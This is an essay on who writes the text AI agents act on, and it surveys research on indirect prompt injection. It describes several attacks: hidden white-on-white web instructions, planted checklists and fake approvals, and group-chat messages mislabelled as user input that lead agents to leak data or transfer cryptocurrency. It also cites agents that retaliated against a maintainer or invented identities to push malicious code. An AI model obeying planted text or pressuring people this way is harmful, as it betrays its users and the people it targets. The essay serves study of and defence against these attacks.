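# Who supplies the prompt when AI agents read tool outputs, web pages and other agents

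## What counts as the prompt when a model works as an agent

A large language model takes in text, usually called the prompt, and produces more text. With a simple chatbot, a person types most of the prompt. An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The software turns the model's outputs into actions and returns the results to the model as more text.

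When an agent does something harmful or strange, people often say that a language model does only what its prompt directs. They use this claim to assign responsibility, reasoning that whoever wrote the prompt answers for the result. They also use it to locate the risk, reasoning that if the behaviour comes from the prompt, checking the prompt is enough to check for danger. But the party held responsible may not be the source of the risk. A court might hold an operator, meaning the person or organisation that configures and runs an agent, liable for harm even though the operator's prompt was innocuous.

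Both uses are implicit in a short exchange from February 2026. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a post on a security blog, quoted a programmer who had rejected an AI agent's contribution to a popular Python library. The agent had then published a hostile article about the programmer. Daniel Feenberg replied in the comments, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." He added that an AI can no more assume responsibility than a typewriter can, and that the blame, if any, belongs to a human. An hour later, another commenter said the agent had independently decided to retaliate. The two commenters disagree, but both seem to assume that either a human directed the agent or it acted on its own. Whatever happened in that case, an agent that reads web pages and strangers' messages could also be steered by somebody else's text.

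The neuroscientist Anil Seth has also defended the claim. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC that agents in a case involving Anthropic were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Seth worried that phrases like "going rogue" make the problem of control harder than it already is. Ahmed also quotes the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, on an agent that had invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute said that risks of autonomy and deception had appeared "without specific prompting".

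Both kinds of statement can be true of the same run. People give the agent a task, but nobody tells it to invent identities. How we describe the run therefore depends largely on how much "told" covers. The essay *Much Ado About Autonomy* takes a broad view. It argues that "agent activity originates in the prompt" because only a human can define the goal, the success criteria and the boundaries. That may well be true of goals, but it is less clearly true of the fifty steps an agent might take towards one, because the agent selects most of them after reading text that the person who set the goal has never seen.

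The claim benefits from an ambiguity in the word "prompt". In the narrow sense, the prompt is what the user typed, perhaps together with the operator's instructions. In the wide sense, it is the context, which is all the text a model reads before it produces its next output, whoever wrote it. The claim is close to trivial in the wide sense, since a model computes its output from its context and its weights (the numbers that training fixed), usually with some randomness in the choice of tokens. But a context can have dozens of authors, so the wide sense doesn't identify anyone to hold responsible. The narrow sense does, which is why the claim can be false in that sense. It is therefore a mistake to defend the claim using the wide sense and then assign responsibility using the narrow one.

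### What goes into the context

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the context, runs the tools and decides when to call the model again. One widely used harness is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to run a personal agent on their own machines. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps of a run in order: receiving a message, assembling the context, calling the model, running tools, streaming the output and storing the record.

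The context typically opens with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the operator, the makers of the harness or both. Then comes the user message, which contains the request from whoever gives the agent its task. To open a file or a web page, the model has to produce a tool call, a piece of structured output that names a tool and fills in its parameters. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the harness intercepts that call. It then runs the tool and adds the result, called the tool output, to the context.

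Text in the prompt can also come from retrieval and memory files. Retrieval searches a store of documents and puts the best-matching passages into the context. A memory file is text on disk that carries notes from one session to the next. Agents need both because the model can't access its own history unless the harness supplies it again.

OpenClaw's *Context* defines context as everything the model receives, including hidden wrappers that the provider (the company that trains the model and usually hosts it) may add. In its sample printout, the system prompt takes up about 9,600 tokens, of which about 6,000 come from files in the agent's folder. Machine-readable tool descriptions, which users do not see as plain text, add roughly 8,000 more. The command that produces this printout reports sizes but not the full wording. Someone who followed Feenberg's suggestion and asked an operator for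 "the prompt" might therefore get an honest answer that omitted most of what the model had read.

### One run, turn by turn

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, a coding agent, and gives an illustrative token count for each item that enters the context. The harness loads about 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. The user then types a single request, to fix a bug that locks people out after a login token refreshes.

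The model answers the request with a tool call to read one source file. The harness fetches the file, appends its 2,400 tokens to the context and calls the model again. That file refers to a second one, so the model makes another tool call to read it. The loop continues through further files, a search, two edits and a run of the test suite. The table totals the items by author, in rough order of arrival.

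| What enters the context | Tokens | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Anthropic |
| Memory file | 680 | The model, in earlier sessions |
| Facts about the machine, tool names, skill descriptions | 850 | The harness and the makers of the tools and skills |
| Two instruction files | 2,120 | The user and the user's team |
| The request | 45 | The user |
| Four source files and a search result | 7,500 | Whoever wrote the code |
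| Two rule files that load alongside matching source files | 670 | The user's team |
| Analysis and two edits | 1,800 | The model |
| Notices from a code formatter | 220 | Software |
| Test results | 1,200 | Software |
| Closing summary | 400 | The model |

The user's request accounts for about 0.2% of the 19,685 total tokens, and the user doesn't see most of the rest. When the agent reads a file, the terminal shows a one-line notice, while the contents go only to the model.

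The user in the simulation next asks for research by a subagent, an agent that receives one part of a task as its instructions. The subagent starts with a fresh context and none of the earlier conversation. Instead of a user's request, it gets a 120-token task written by the main model. It reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, which becomes tool output for the main agent. Even on the narrow reading, a model wrote the subagent's prompt, although somebody tracing responsibility can follow the chain back to the user's request.

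The prompt's authorship can also change during a long session. When the context fills up, the harness can compact it by replacing the conversation with a structured summary. Anthropic says the summary keeps the user's requests and intent, among other things, but the context no longer contains the original conversation word for word.

Real tasks often run longer than this one. Suppose, with figures made up for illustration, that a context holds 30 tokens from the user, 3,000 from the operator, 80,000 of tool output and 15,000 of the agent's own earlier text, for a total of 98,030. The user wrote about 0.03% of the context, and the user and operator together wrote about 3%. Tool output makes up about 82%, and the agent's own text about 15%.

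These shares measure who wrote the text, not how much each part influences the model. Thirty tokens that set the goal may shape everything after them, and one sentence on a web page can decide an action, while 80,000 tokens of test logs may change nothing. The shares do show that someone who has read everything the user and the operator wrote has inspected very little of the text.

### Agents that start without a message

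Claude Code in the simulation waits for someone to type, but an OpenClaw agent can run continuously, take messages over chat and email, and start work on a schedule. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six of these agents email accounts, a chat server and a command line, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks.

The operator configures such an agent through text files in its folder. AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions, USER.md describes its user, and SOUL.md sets out its persona, tone and limits. The harness inserts these files into the context on every turn. In the set-up that Shapira and colleagues describe, the agent can edit all of them. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request to tell the user about any change.

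An operator who wrote SOUL.md in January may therefore not have written everything it contains in March. If the agent adds a line after a conversation with a stranger, the harness inserts that line into the system prompt along with the operator's own sentences. To find out who wrote the system prompt, a reader then needs the file's history as well as its current text.

The scheduled wake-ups are called heartbeats. In the version that Shapira and colleagues used, the harness started a turn every 30 minutes by default. Its stock instruction told the agent to follow a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md and raise anything that needed attention. If nothing did, the agent replied with a fixed code word, and the harness discarded the reply. Separate cron jobs could run at a set time.

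Earlier documentation, from when the project was called Clawdbot, gives the default wording, which included the instruction "Checkup sometimes on your human". The harness sent this text verbatim as the user message, so someone reading the logs would take a sentence that came with the software for the user's own words. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in another harness, Hermes, where a scheduled prompt enters the conversation as a plain user-role message. In Hermes, the user can supply the wording, and the harness repeats it whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed.

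OpenClaw has since reorganised the feature. As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a heartbeat as an ordinary scheduled job. Explicit setup creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. The harness no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. Instead, each job has private notes that enter the context when it runs, and the agent may update them during the run. The operator can edit or delete the job, but a scheduled turn can still begin without a message from anyone and rely partly on notes the agent wrote for itself.

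Shapira and colleagues report that, over the two weeks they studied, humans triggered most of their agents' actions and supplied most of the high-level direction. The agents very rarely used heartbeats or timed jobs to pursue a goal on their own, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even after their operators had told them to act autonomously. Scheduling bugs may explain part of this pattern, although it persisted after a fix.

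### When an outsider writes the instruction

Much of what an agent reads is third-party text, written by someone whose instructions the agent is not meant to follow. Most of it is harmless, though some, such as an outdated manual, can mislead an agent by accident. In indirect prompt injection, someone deliberately places instructions in third-party text so that an agent that reads them will follow them. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text.

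Restricting who can message an agent and writing firm safety rules into its system prompt are both sensible precautions, but OpenClaw warns against relying on either alone. According to its *Prompt injection*, search results, web pages, emails and attachments can all carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. Its *System prompt* describes the safety guardrails in the prompt as advisory. For enforcement, it directs operators to controls outside the model's text, such as limiting which tools the agent may use and requiring a human to approve commands.

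### Four questions in place of one

If the context has many authors, "who wrote the prompt?" is too coarse a question. Ahmed quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on the result, a "shell game" in which designer, deployer, business client and end user can each plead that nobody really knows yet who is responsible. A diagram in *AI Agents are not ready* separates the parties further, into the trainer of the model, its host, the developer of the harness, the user, and third parties such as websites and other agents. For any particular action, there are four things to find out:

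- Who wrote the text that decided the action?
- Who let that text into the context?
- Whose permissions did the agent use?
- Who trained the model to respond to the text as it did?

In an invented example, a user tells an agent to forward last month's invoices to an accountant, and it does. The user wrote the text that determined what the agent did, put it into the context and gave the agent access to a mail account. The provider trained the model to comply, as everyone wanted. The claim works well in this case, and the four questions are unnecessary.

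Suppose the user asks only for a summary of new mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a line asking any AI assistant to forward the invoices to an outside address, and the agent does so, using the user's permissions. The stranger wrote the text that decided what the agent did. The user let that text in by connecting the mailbox, and so did the makers of the harness, whose software placed the message where the model would read it. Someone who checked only what the user typed would find a harmless request for a summary, and blaming the user would overlook the stranger.

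The answers would change again if the agent had copied the stranger's line into a memory file a week earlier. It would then be acting on its own note, and the run might not involve the mailbox at all. The operator who left the file open to such edits would have a larger part in the answer to the second question.

The question about training is the easiest to forget because the model's weights aren't in the context. OpenClaw cites a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given the same email from the stranger and the same request from the user, one model might send out the invoices while another might not.

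## Why text in the context does not show who wrote it

A little notation makes the ambiguity in "the prompt" easier to handle. Call the context x and divide it by author into operator text s (counting the harness's standing text with it), user text u, third-party text r and the agent's own earlier text o. The next action, a, is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on all four:

p(a | x), where x = (s, u, r, o)

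*AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, uses much the same model. It treats an agent as a random function of a system instruction, a user instruction and an untrusted observation.

In these terms, there is a good case for the claim, because the weights don't change while people use the model, and past sessions matter only if the harness puts a record of them into x. Apart from random sampling, any difference between two runs of the same model must come from a difference in x. An engineer who has all of x can therefore rerun the model on it many times and see how often a strange action recurs, without a theory of the agent's goals.

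But it supports the claim only in the wide, nearly trivial sense, where the prompt is all of x. In the narrow sense, where the prompt is s and u, we can test the claim. Start two runs with the same s and u, change only what a web page says, and the actions should come out the same:

p(a | s, u, r, o) = p(a | s, u, r′, o) for every r and r′

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, came close to running this test. Their agent, built on GPT-5, could recommend one of three options to a simulated user. The task, the user's profile and the facts about each option stayed the same, and only the text that one seller attached to its own option changed. One version was neutral, and the other contained instructions to keep that option in focus, connect it to what the agent knew about the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. The second version led more users to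 accept the seller's option in all 18 pairings of test environment and user model. The average gain was 77.4 percentage points in the most affected environment and 33.7 in the least. The users were language models too, so the effect on people could be much smaller, but the outcome changed while s and u stayed the same.

The user's instruction explains why the agent opened the seller's page, but not what text the page contained. A defender of the claim therefore can't attribute that text to the user just because the user sent the agent there.

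### One sequence, no author field

An agent could discount r if the model could identify which parts of x belong to r. The harness can often identify them, at least roughly, because it fetched the page. But it passes everything to the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Role markers in the sequence label the next stretch as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and these markers are also tokens.

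Role markers are sometimes lost when messages are converted to a model's format. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that the standard message format of Gemma-3, an open model from Google, has only user and model roles, so a system message becomes a user turn and a tool message disappears. Even perfect markers would identify only the channel the text came through, not its author, because a single tool output can contain a hotel's description of itself, two hundred guest reviews and an advertisement.

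A user's message can also contain text the user didn't write, since people paste things. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models a pasted text to edit, with a stray remark from the user on the line below it. In one case the user mentioned having barely slept, and the model added this to the technical question it was editing. Every model made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. A blank line before the remark didn't help. Explicit markers around the pasted text reduced the error significantly in 19 of the 20 models, for example from 19.0% to 2.0% in Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% in GPT-5.6-sol. The examples were constructed, so these rates don't measure how often the error happens in ordinary use. They do show that models can misjudge who wrote a text even when there is no attacker. The error was the reverse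 of prompt injection, since the models treated the user's own words as pasted material.

Researchers had earlier measured the more familiar error, in which a model mistakes data for an instruction. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) inserted an unrelated request, such as a question about what a group of crows is called, into either a model's instructions or the text it was supposed to process. Among the cases where the model follows the request when it appears in the instructions, their score is the share in which the model ignores it when it appears in the data. A model that joined its two inputs together would score zero. On 9,160 items, none of the models they tested separated instructions from data well. They also give a harmless example in which a colleague's email included a request for confirmation, and a model told to summarise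 the email and never act on requests in it sent the confirmation anyway.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) sorts the cues a model could use to tell who is speaking into content (the style and meaning of a message) and structure (the tokens around it). Models use both imperfectly. To test which cue has more influence, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

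Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to real users' messages that they had relabelled as tool output. Across four models, it still put the probability that the text came from a user at 76% to 88%, and from a tool at no more than 20%. The further a token was from the start of the context, the less it registered as system text, and inserting genuine system markers later on did not change this. They also found that the more an injected command registered as user text, the more often the agent followed it. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

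Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can remove the problem completely. Imagine picking a piece of the model's internal representation at random, equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and guessing which. The lowest achievable error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time. At the model's first layer some overlap is certain, because the word "help" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. For deeper layers, where the model has mixed in information from the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues have to assume the overlap, and they support the assumption with measurements on one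 small model. The result also rules out only a guarantee. An error rate of one in a million would satisfy the theorem and might satisfy most operators.

One paper treats role markers as forgeable because an attacker can type them too, but Ye and colleagues describe markers that software inserts and users can't control. This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the probe results suggest that models often identify a text's role by its style even when a genuine marker indicates a different role.

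Developers can build something closer to an author field. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vector of every data token by a fixed amount, so that "help" in a document enters the model as a different vector from "help" in an instruction. This raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with conventional versions of the same models trained on the same examples. But the field has only two values, instruction and data, so the hotel and its two hundred guests would all get the same one. The surrounding software also has to fill in the field correctly.

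Without a field that records who wrote each piece of text, it is hard to tell whose text led to an action. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, proposes that a browser agent stop making web requests once its context holds pages from several sites, because nobody can determine which site influenced the output. An investigator with full logs could perhaps find out later by rerunning the step with one page removed, but the browser has to decide immediately.

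### The confused deputy

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

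Hardy finds nothing wrong with the code that wrote the output. It was correct when written, and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The remedy was a "capability", a single object that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A user without access to the billing file would have had no such object to pass on.

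An agent that forwards a user's invoices at a stranger's request is like the compiler. Each does only what its input directs, but knowing this about the compiler would not have helped the company find out what went wrong.

People also compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Both attacks work because the system treats data as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that the fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query, doesn't work for prompt injection. With a parameterised query, the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never runs the text as a command.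 A language model has no such separation and only ever predicts the next token.

Role markers do leave some trace in the model, or Ye and colleagues' probes could not have learned the roles. But this trace separates instructions from data much more weakly than a parameterised query does. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage with ordinary software. For example, the post recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

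The database fix also doesn't carry over to models because a model's decision may be supposed to depend on the text it reads, whereas a visitor's text should never change which command a database runs. In David C's example, a model reads a CV and decides whether the candidate gets an interview. The CV is supposed to affect that decision, but hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate is not. Even perfect separation of channels would leave open how much the CV may change the decision.

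### What a hotel's page may change

The equation that tests the narrow claim is a form of noninterference, a computer science property that holds when changing a protected input does not change some observable output. Here it means that untrusted input cannot affect the agent's actions. *PACE* (2026), a proposal for restricting agents' tool calls, credits the idea to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer and uses it as a standard for comparison, but does not claim to achieve it.

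No useful agent could satisfy noninterference, which requires the agent to act the same way whenever the operator's and user's text is the same. A user asks an agent to book the cheapest room near the station. If Hotel A charges €120 and Hotel B charges €130, the agent should book A. If B's page then drops its price to €110, the agent should book B. The action changes although the operator's and user's text does not, which violates noninterference. To satisfy it, the agent would have to ignore the prices when choosing a hotel. Pant and colleagues make the same point about answering questions, which would be impossible if untrusted text could have no influence.

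Suppose B's page also had a line with instructions for AI assistants to forward the user's recent emails to the hotel. Almost everyone would agree that this line should not change what the assistant does.

"Create an account before booking" is a harder case. It is an instruction from a stranger, but it also states a fact about how the site works, and a person booking the room would probably comply. Complying gives the hotel the user's details and may mean accepting its terms. Some users would rather pay €10 more at A than register with B. Whether the agent should create the account depends on what this user would count as part of booking a room, which the user probably never said. The agent could be certain that the hotel wrote the sentence and still not know whether to comply.

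*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with such cases through delegation. If a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, the steps in the recipe carry the user's authority, but only within the scope of that request. This seems right to me for the recipe, but it doesn't resolve the hotel case, because the scope of "book a room" is unclear.

Text can also sway an agent without instructing it to do anything. B's page might say that leading experts consider it the finest hotel in the city. For this, Qu and colleagues define a property called judgment integrity:

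J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the data the agent has to read, J is its decision, and δ is any added text that doesn't change the correct answer. The definition allows the price to affect the decision but not the boast, which noninterference cannot do. But applying it requires knowing the correct answer. That is easy for the cheapest room and much harder for the nicest one, because praise from a guest is much stronger evidence than the same praise from the hotel, so the answer again depends on who wrote the text.

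*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) takes a different approach that focuses on secrecy. A calendar assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free violates noninterference, even though the user wants this. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan, under the same software restrictions, but never obeys untrusted text. A disclosure counts against the real agent only if no input could have made the reference agent disclose the same thing. Under this test, the agent may share the calendar but not send out a private reset code. In the hotel case, forwarding the emails would also fail the test, while creating an account would depend on whether the plan included it. The method requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each step as it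 goes.

Noninterference can still hold for part of a system. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a noninterference theorem for a harness that labels data by source and keeps trusted and untrusted data apart. The software around the model provides this guarantee, and someone still has to decide what a hotel's price may influence.

### The same context in another model

The best argument for the claim assumed fixed weights, so it left out training. If θ stands for the weights, the distribution is p(a | x, θ), and we can just as well hold x fixed and change θ.

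Panthi and colleagues gave different models the same messages, and the rates ranged from 7.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to 66.7% for OLMo-2-32B. In Zverev and colleagues' example, Phi-3 and Llama-3 answered the stray question about crows, while two Gemma models ignored it and continued the task. Each model has its own message format, so the contexts weren't identical token for token, but the people involved had written the same words.

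Comparing two runs of one model shows only the influence of the text, while comparing two models on one task shows only the influence of the model. The person who wrote the prompt usually had no part in the training.

### People are fooled too

People also read text without knowing who wrote it, and forged letters and phishing emails can deceive them. Ye and colleagues compare agents with people, who treat a transfer request from a manager as routine and the same request from a stranger as a possible disaster. People can often check the source outside the text, for instance by calling the manager back. An agent could do some of this too if its harness verified senders or let it ask the user, so the difference between agents and people is largely one of degree.

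People rarely mistake a letter for their own thoughts, but a model seems able to mistake text in a user's message for its own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues put forged reasoning in the model's style into a user's message, their probe gave it an average probability of 79% of being the model's reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning.

In any case, the objection doesn't support the claim. When a forged invoice fools a clerk, we ask who forged it, how it reached the clerk, why the clerk could pay it without a second signature, and whether anyone had taught the clerk to spot a forgery. We don't conclude that the clerk only followed the employer's instructions.

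## Experiments in which an agent reads text written to redirect it

Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes an experiment by researchers at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg. An employee asks a company's agent, which can search the web and the company's internal documents, to look something up. The agent opens a blog post with hidden instructions, written in white on a white background, to find a secret in the internal documents and send it to an outside server. The researchers tested each model with 1,068 variants of this attack. Some models consistently followed the hidden instructions, while others resisted nearly all of them. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones.

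In most experiments on indirect prompt injection, the researchers write a legitimate task for the user, plant an instruction in something the agent will read, and let the agent run. The user's and operator's text stays fixed, so these experiments test the claim in its narrow sense.

Researchers usually report two scores. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction, and task completion is the share in which it does what the user asked. Both are needed because an agent that gave up whenever a document looked suspicious would have an attack success rate near zero but be of little use. Training can push a model toward this kind of failure. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on successful injections, and one training method cut the share of attack-free tasks it completed from 40% to about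 16%.

A careful experiment also needs a control run without the planted instruction, since the agent might have taken the action anyway. This is plausible when the action is recommending a product, but unlikely when it is emailing a wallet's recovery phrase to a stranger.

In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in outside content could control applications built on language models. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to agents with tools, which planted text could lead to take harmful actions or leak private data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a shared, simulated environment with 97 user tasks. He and colleagues were still using it in November 2026.

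### An agent with working accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw on a server with a live browser, test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance. They used live services because a simulated mailbox can miss failures that depend on who actually sent a message or what a tool call does. They ran 169 cases on each of five models. Every case combined a channel, a technique and one of five goals, such as switching off the firewall, forwarding a summary of private mail or transferring cryptocurrency. One technique was to put the harmful step at the end of a plausible checklist, and another was to include a series of fabricated approvals for it.

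A case counted as a success only if the planted text affected the run and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged this, and the researchers also checked for real effects, such as sent emails and transaction records. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Where the planted text was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
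|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| File on the machine | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Code repository | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tutorial on the web | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 15 of them group chats. Without the group chats, its failure rate would be 1.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's would still be 22.7%. The repository row has only four cases, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so small differences between models mean little.

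In the group-chat row, every model failed every time. The attacker's account had never paired with the agent and could not message it privately. But Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model with the user role, while tool outputs had a separate role. A stranger's request to transfer money therefore reached the model with the same label as a request from the user.

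The instruction was in a user message that the person whose money moved had not written. Because it was in a user message, one could still say that the models did exactly what their prompt directed.

Several parties could each have prevented the transfer. The stranger wrote the request, the makers of OpenClaw chose the label, the operator put an agent with a wallet into a group chat, and the provider trained a model that would move money because of a chat message. The experiment can show that some of these things made a difference. For instance, planted files worked half the time with GLM-5 and never with Claude Opus 4.6. But dividing the blame requires knowing what each party knew, had promised and could reasonably have done, and a test in which the researchers play the stranger, the operator and the user doesn't provide those facts.

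### When the user agrees to what the attacker wants

The attacks on OpenClaw had goals that no user would endorse. But in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a seller's text steered an agent's recommendations, and the user can still get a working product when the seller gets a sale. An auditor who checked only for unfinished tasks and forbidden actions might find nothing wrong, so the researchers counted how often the simulated user explicitly chose the seller's option.

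They also added the seller's instructions in stages to see which mattered. In one environment, with GPT-5 playing both the agent and the user, the user chose the seller's option in 11.8% of runs when the text was neutral. An instruction to keep the option in focus raised this to 43.8%, and adding a second instruction, to connect the option to what the agent knew about the user, raised it to 79.9%. When the researchers replaced the second instruction with one to offer help with next steps, the user chose the option in only 34.0% of runs, even though the agent recommended it in 98%. With all three instructions, the user chose it in 88.2%.

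The seller knew nothing about any particular user. It gave the agent a general instruction to personalise the pitch, and the agent found the personal reasons in notes it had permission to read. So neither the seller nor the user wrote the most persuasive part of the pitch.

The steering had limits. Wang and colleagues replayed 43 of the agent's proposals to simulated users, who accepted 90.7% of those that correctly matched the option to their needs. When the researchers changed the proposals so that the configuration no longer fitted, the users rejected all of them, however long the pitch. Every option in the main experiment also met the user's core requirements, so it is less obvious that the user was harmed, although in some runs the seller's option was worse on quality and cost.

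In a smaller test of 25 conversations, the outside party wanted the user to do things like join an event or take on unpaid work. The agent supported that goal in 32% of conversations when the notice's hidden data contained no instructions and in 92% when it did. The number of users who fully agreed rose from two to six. Because the test was so small, the change in the agent's behaviour is much better established than the change in the users' decisions.

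### One model, many scores

The public contest with 272,000 attacks, which OpenClaw's documentation cites, produced some of the lowest attack success rates for commercial models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attacked 13 models. The rules helped participants by letting them read the conversation up to the point of attack, telling them exactly which action they had to cause, and letting them watch the agent's response before trying again. But participants also had to hide the attack from the user, which made success harder.

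The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But they asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because real attackers would know less. That seems too strong, because the average includes many people's failed drafts, whereas a skilled attacker would publish only the draft that worked.

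Providers report their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful example because several groups have published figures for it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives the coding and screen-control results from Anthropic's February 2026 card. The browser results come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of unofficial notes on a later card. The OpenClaw results come from Zhao and colleagues.

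| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw, tutorial on the web | 0% |
| OpenClaw, group chat | 100% |
| Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Controlling a screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Controlling a screen, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Using a browser | 80.4% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 7.4% |

The model weights were the same in every row, but the channel, the surrounding software, the attacker's skill and the number of tries varied. An attack success rate therefore describes the model together with these conditions, and quoting it as a property of the model alone leaves out most of the factors that produced it.

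Later models did much better. According to the same unofficial notes, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, succeeded in 0.43% of single attempts when the model was controlling a screen, and in 1 of 148 browser tests without safeguards. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the June card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding had a 0% success rate in February, so the attackers in the later test were probably stronger. Anthropic has since released newer models, most recently Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

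OpenAI's results also vary by channel. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The direct figure has little bearing on the claim, because a direct attack arrives in the user's own message. NeuralTrust, a security company, quotes the same model's robustness scores as 1.000 on connectors, which link it to outside services, and 0.910 on function calling. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about 9% of function-calling attacks succeeded. In September 2026, OpenAI described the newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

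Outside testers measured attacks on two older Google models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest and 29.6% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw. The tests have too little in common to show that the later model was worse.

The best of these results partly support the claim. An agent that ignores planted instructions more than 99 times in 100 is usually working from the user's request, even on hostile pages. But an attacker can choose the channel where the agent is most likely to follow planted instructions, and may need to succeed only once.

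### Attackers who can try again

A fixed, or static, attack is a text written in advance. The tester shows it to the agent once and records what happens. An adaptive attacker watches the agent's response, rewrites the text and tries again. "Adaptive" also commonly describes an attacker who knows which defence is in place, so He and colleagues call the attacker who keeps rewriting "iterative-adaptive".

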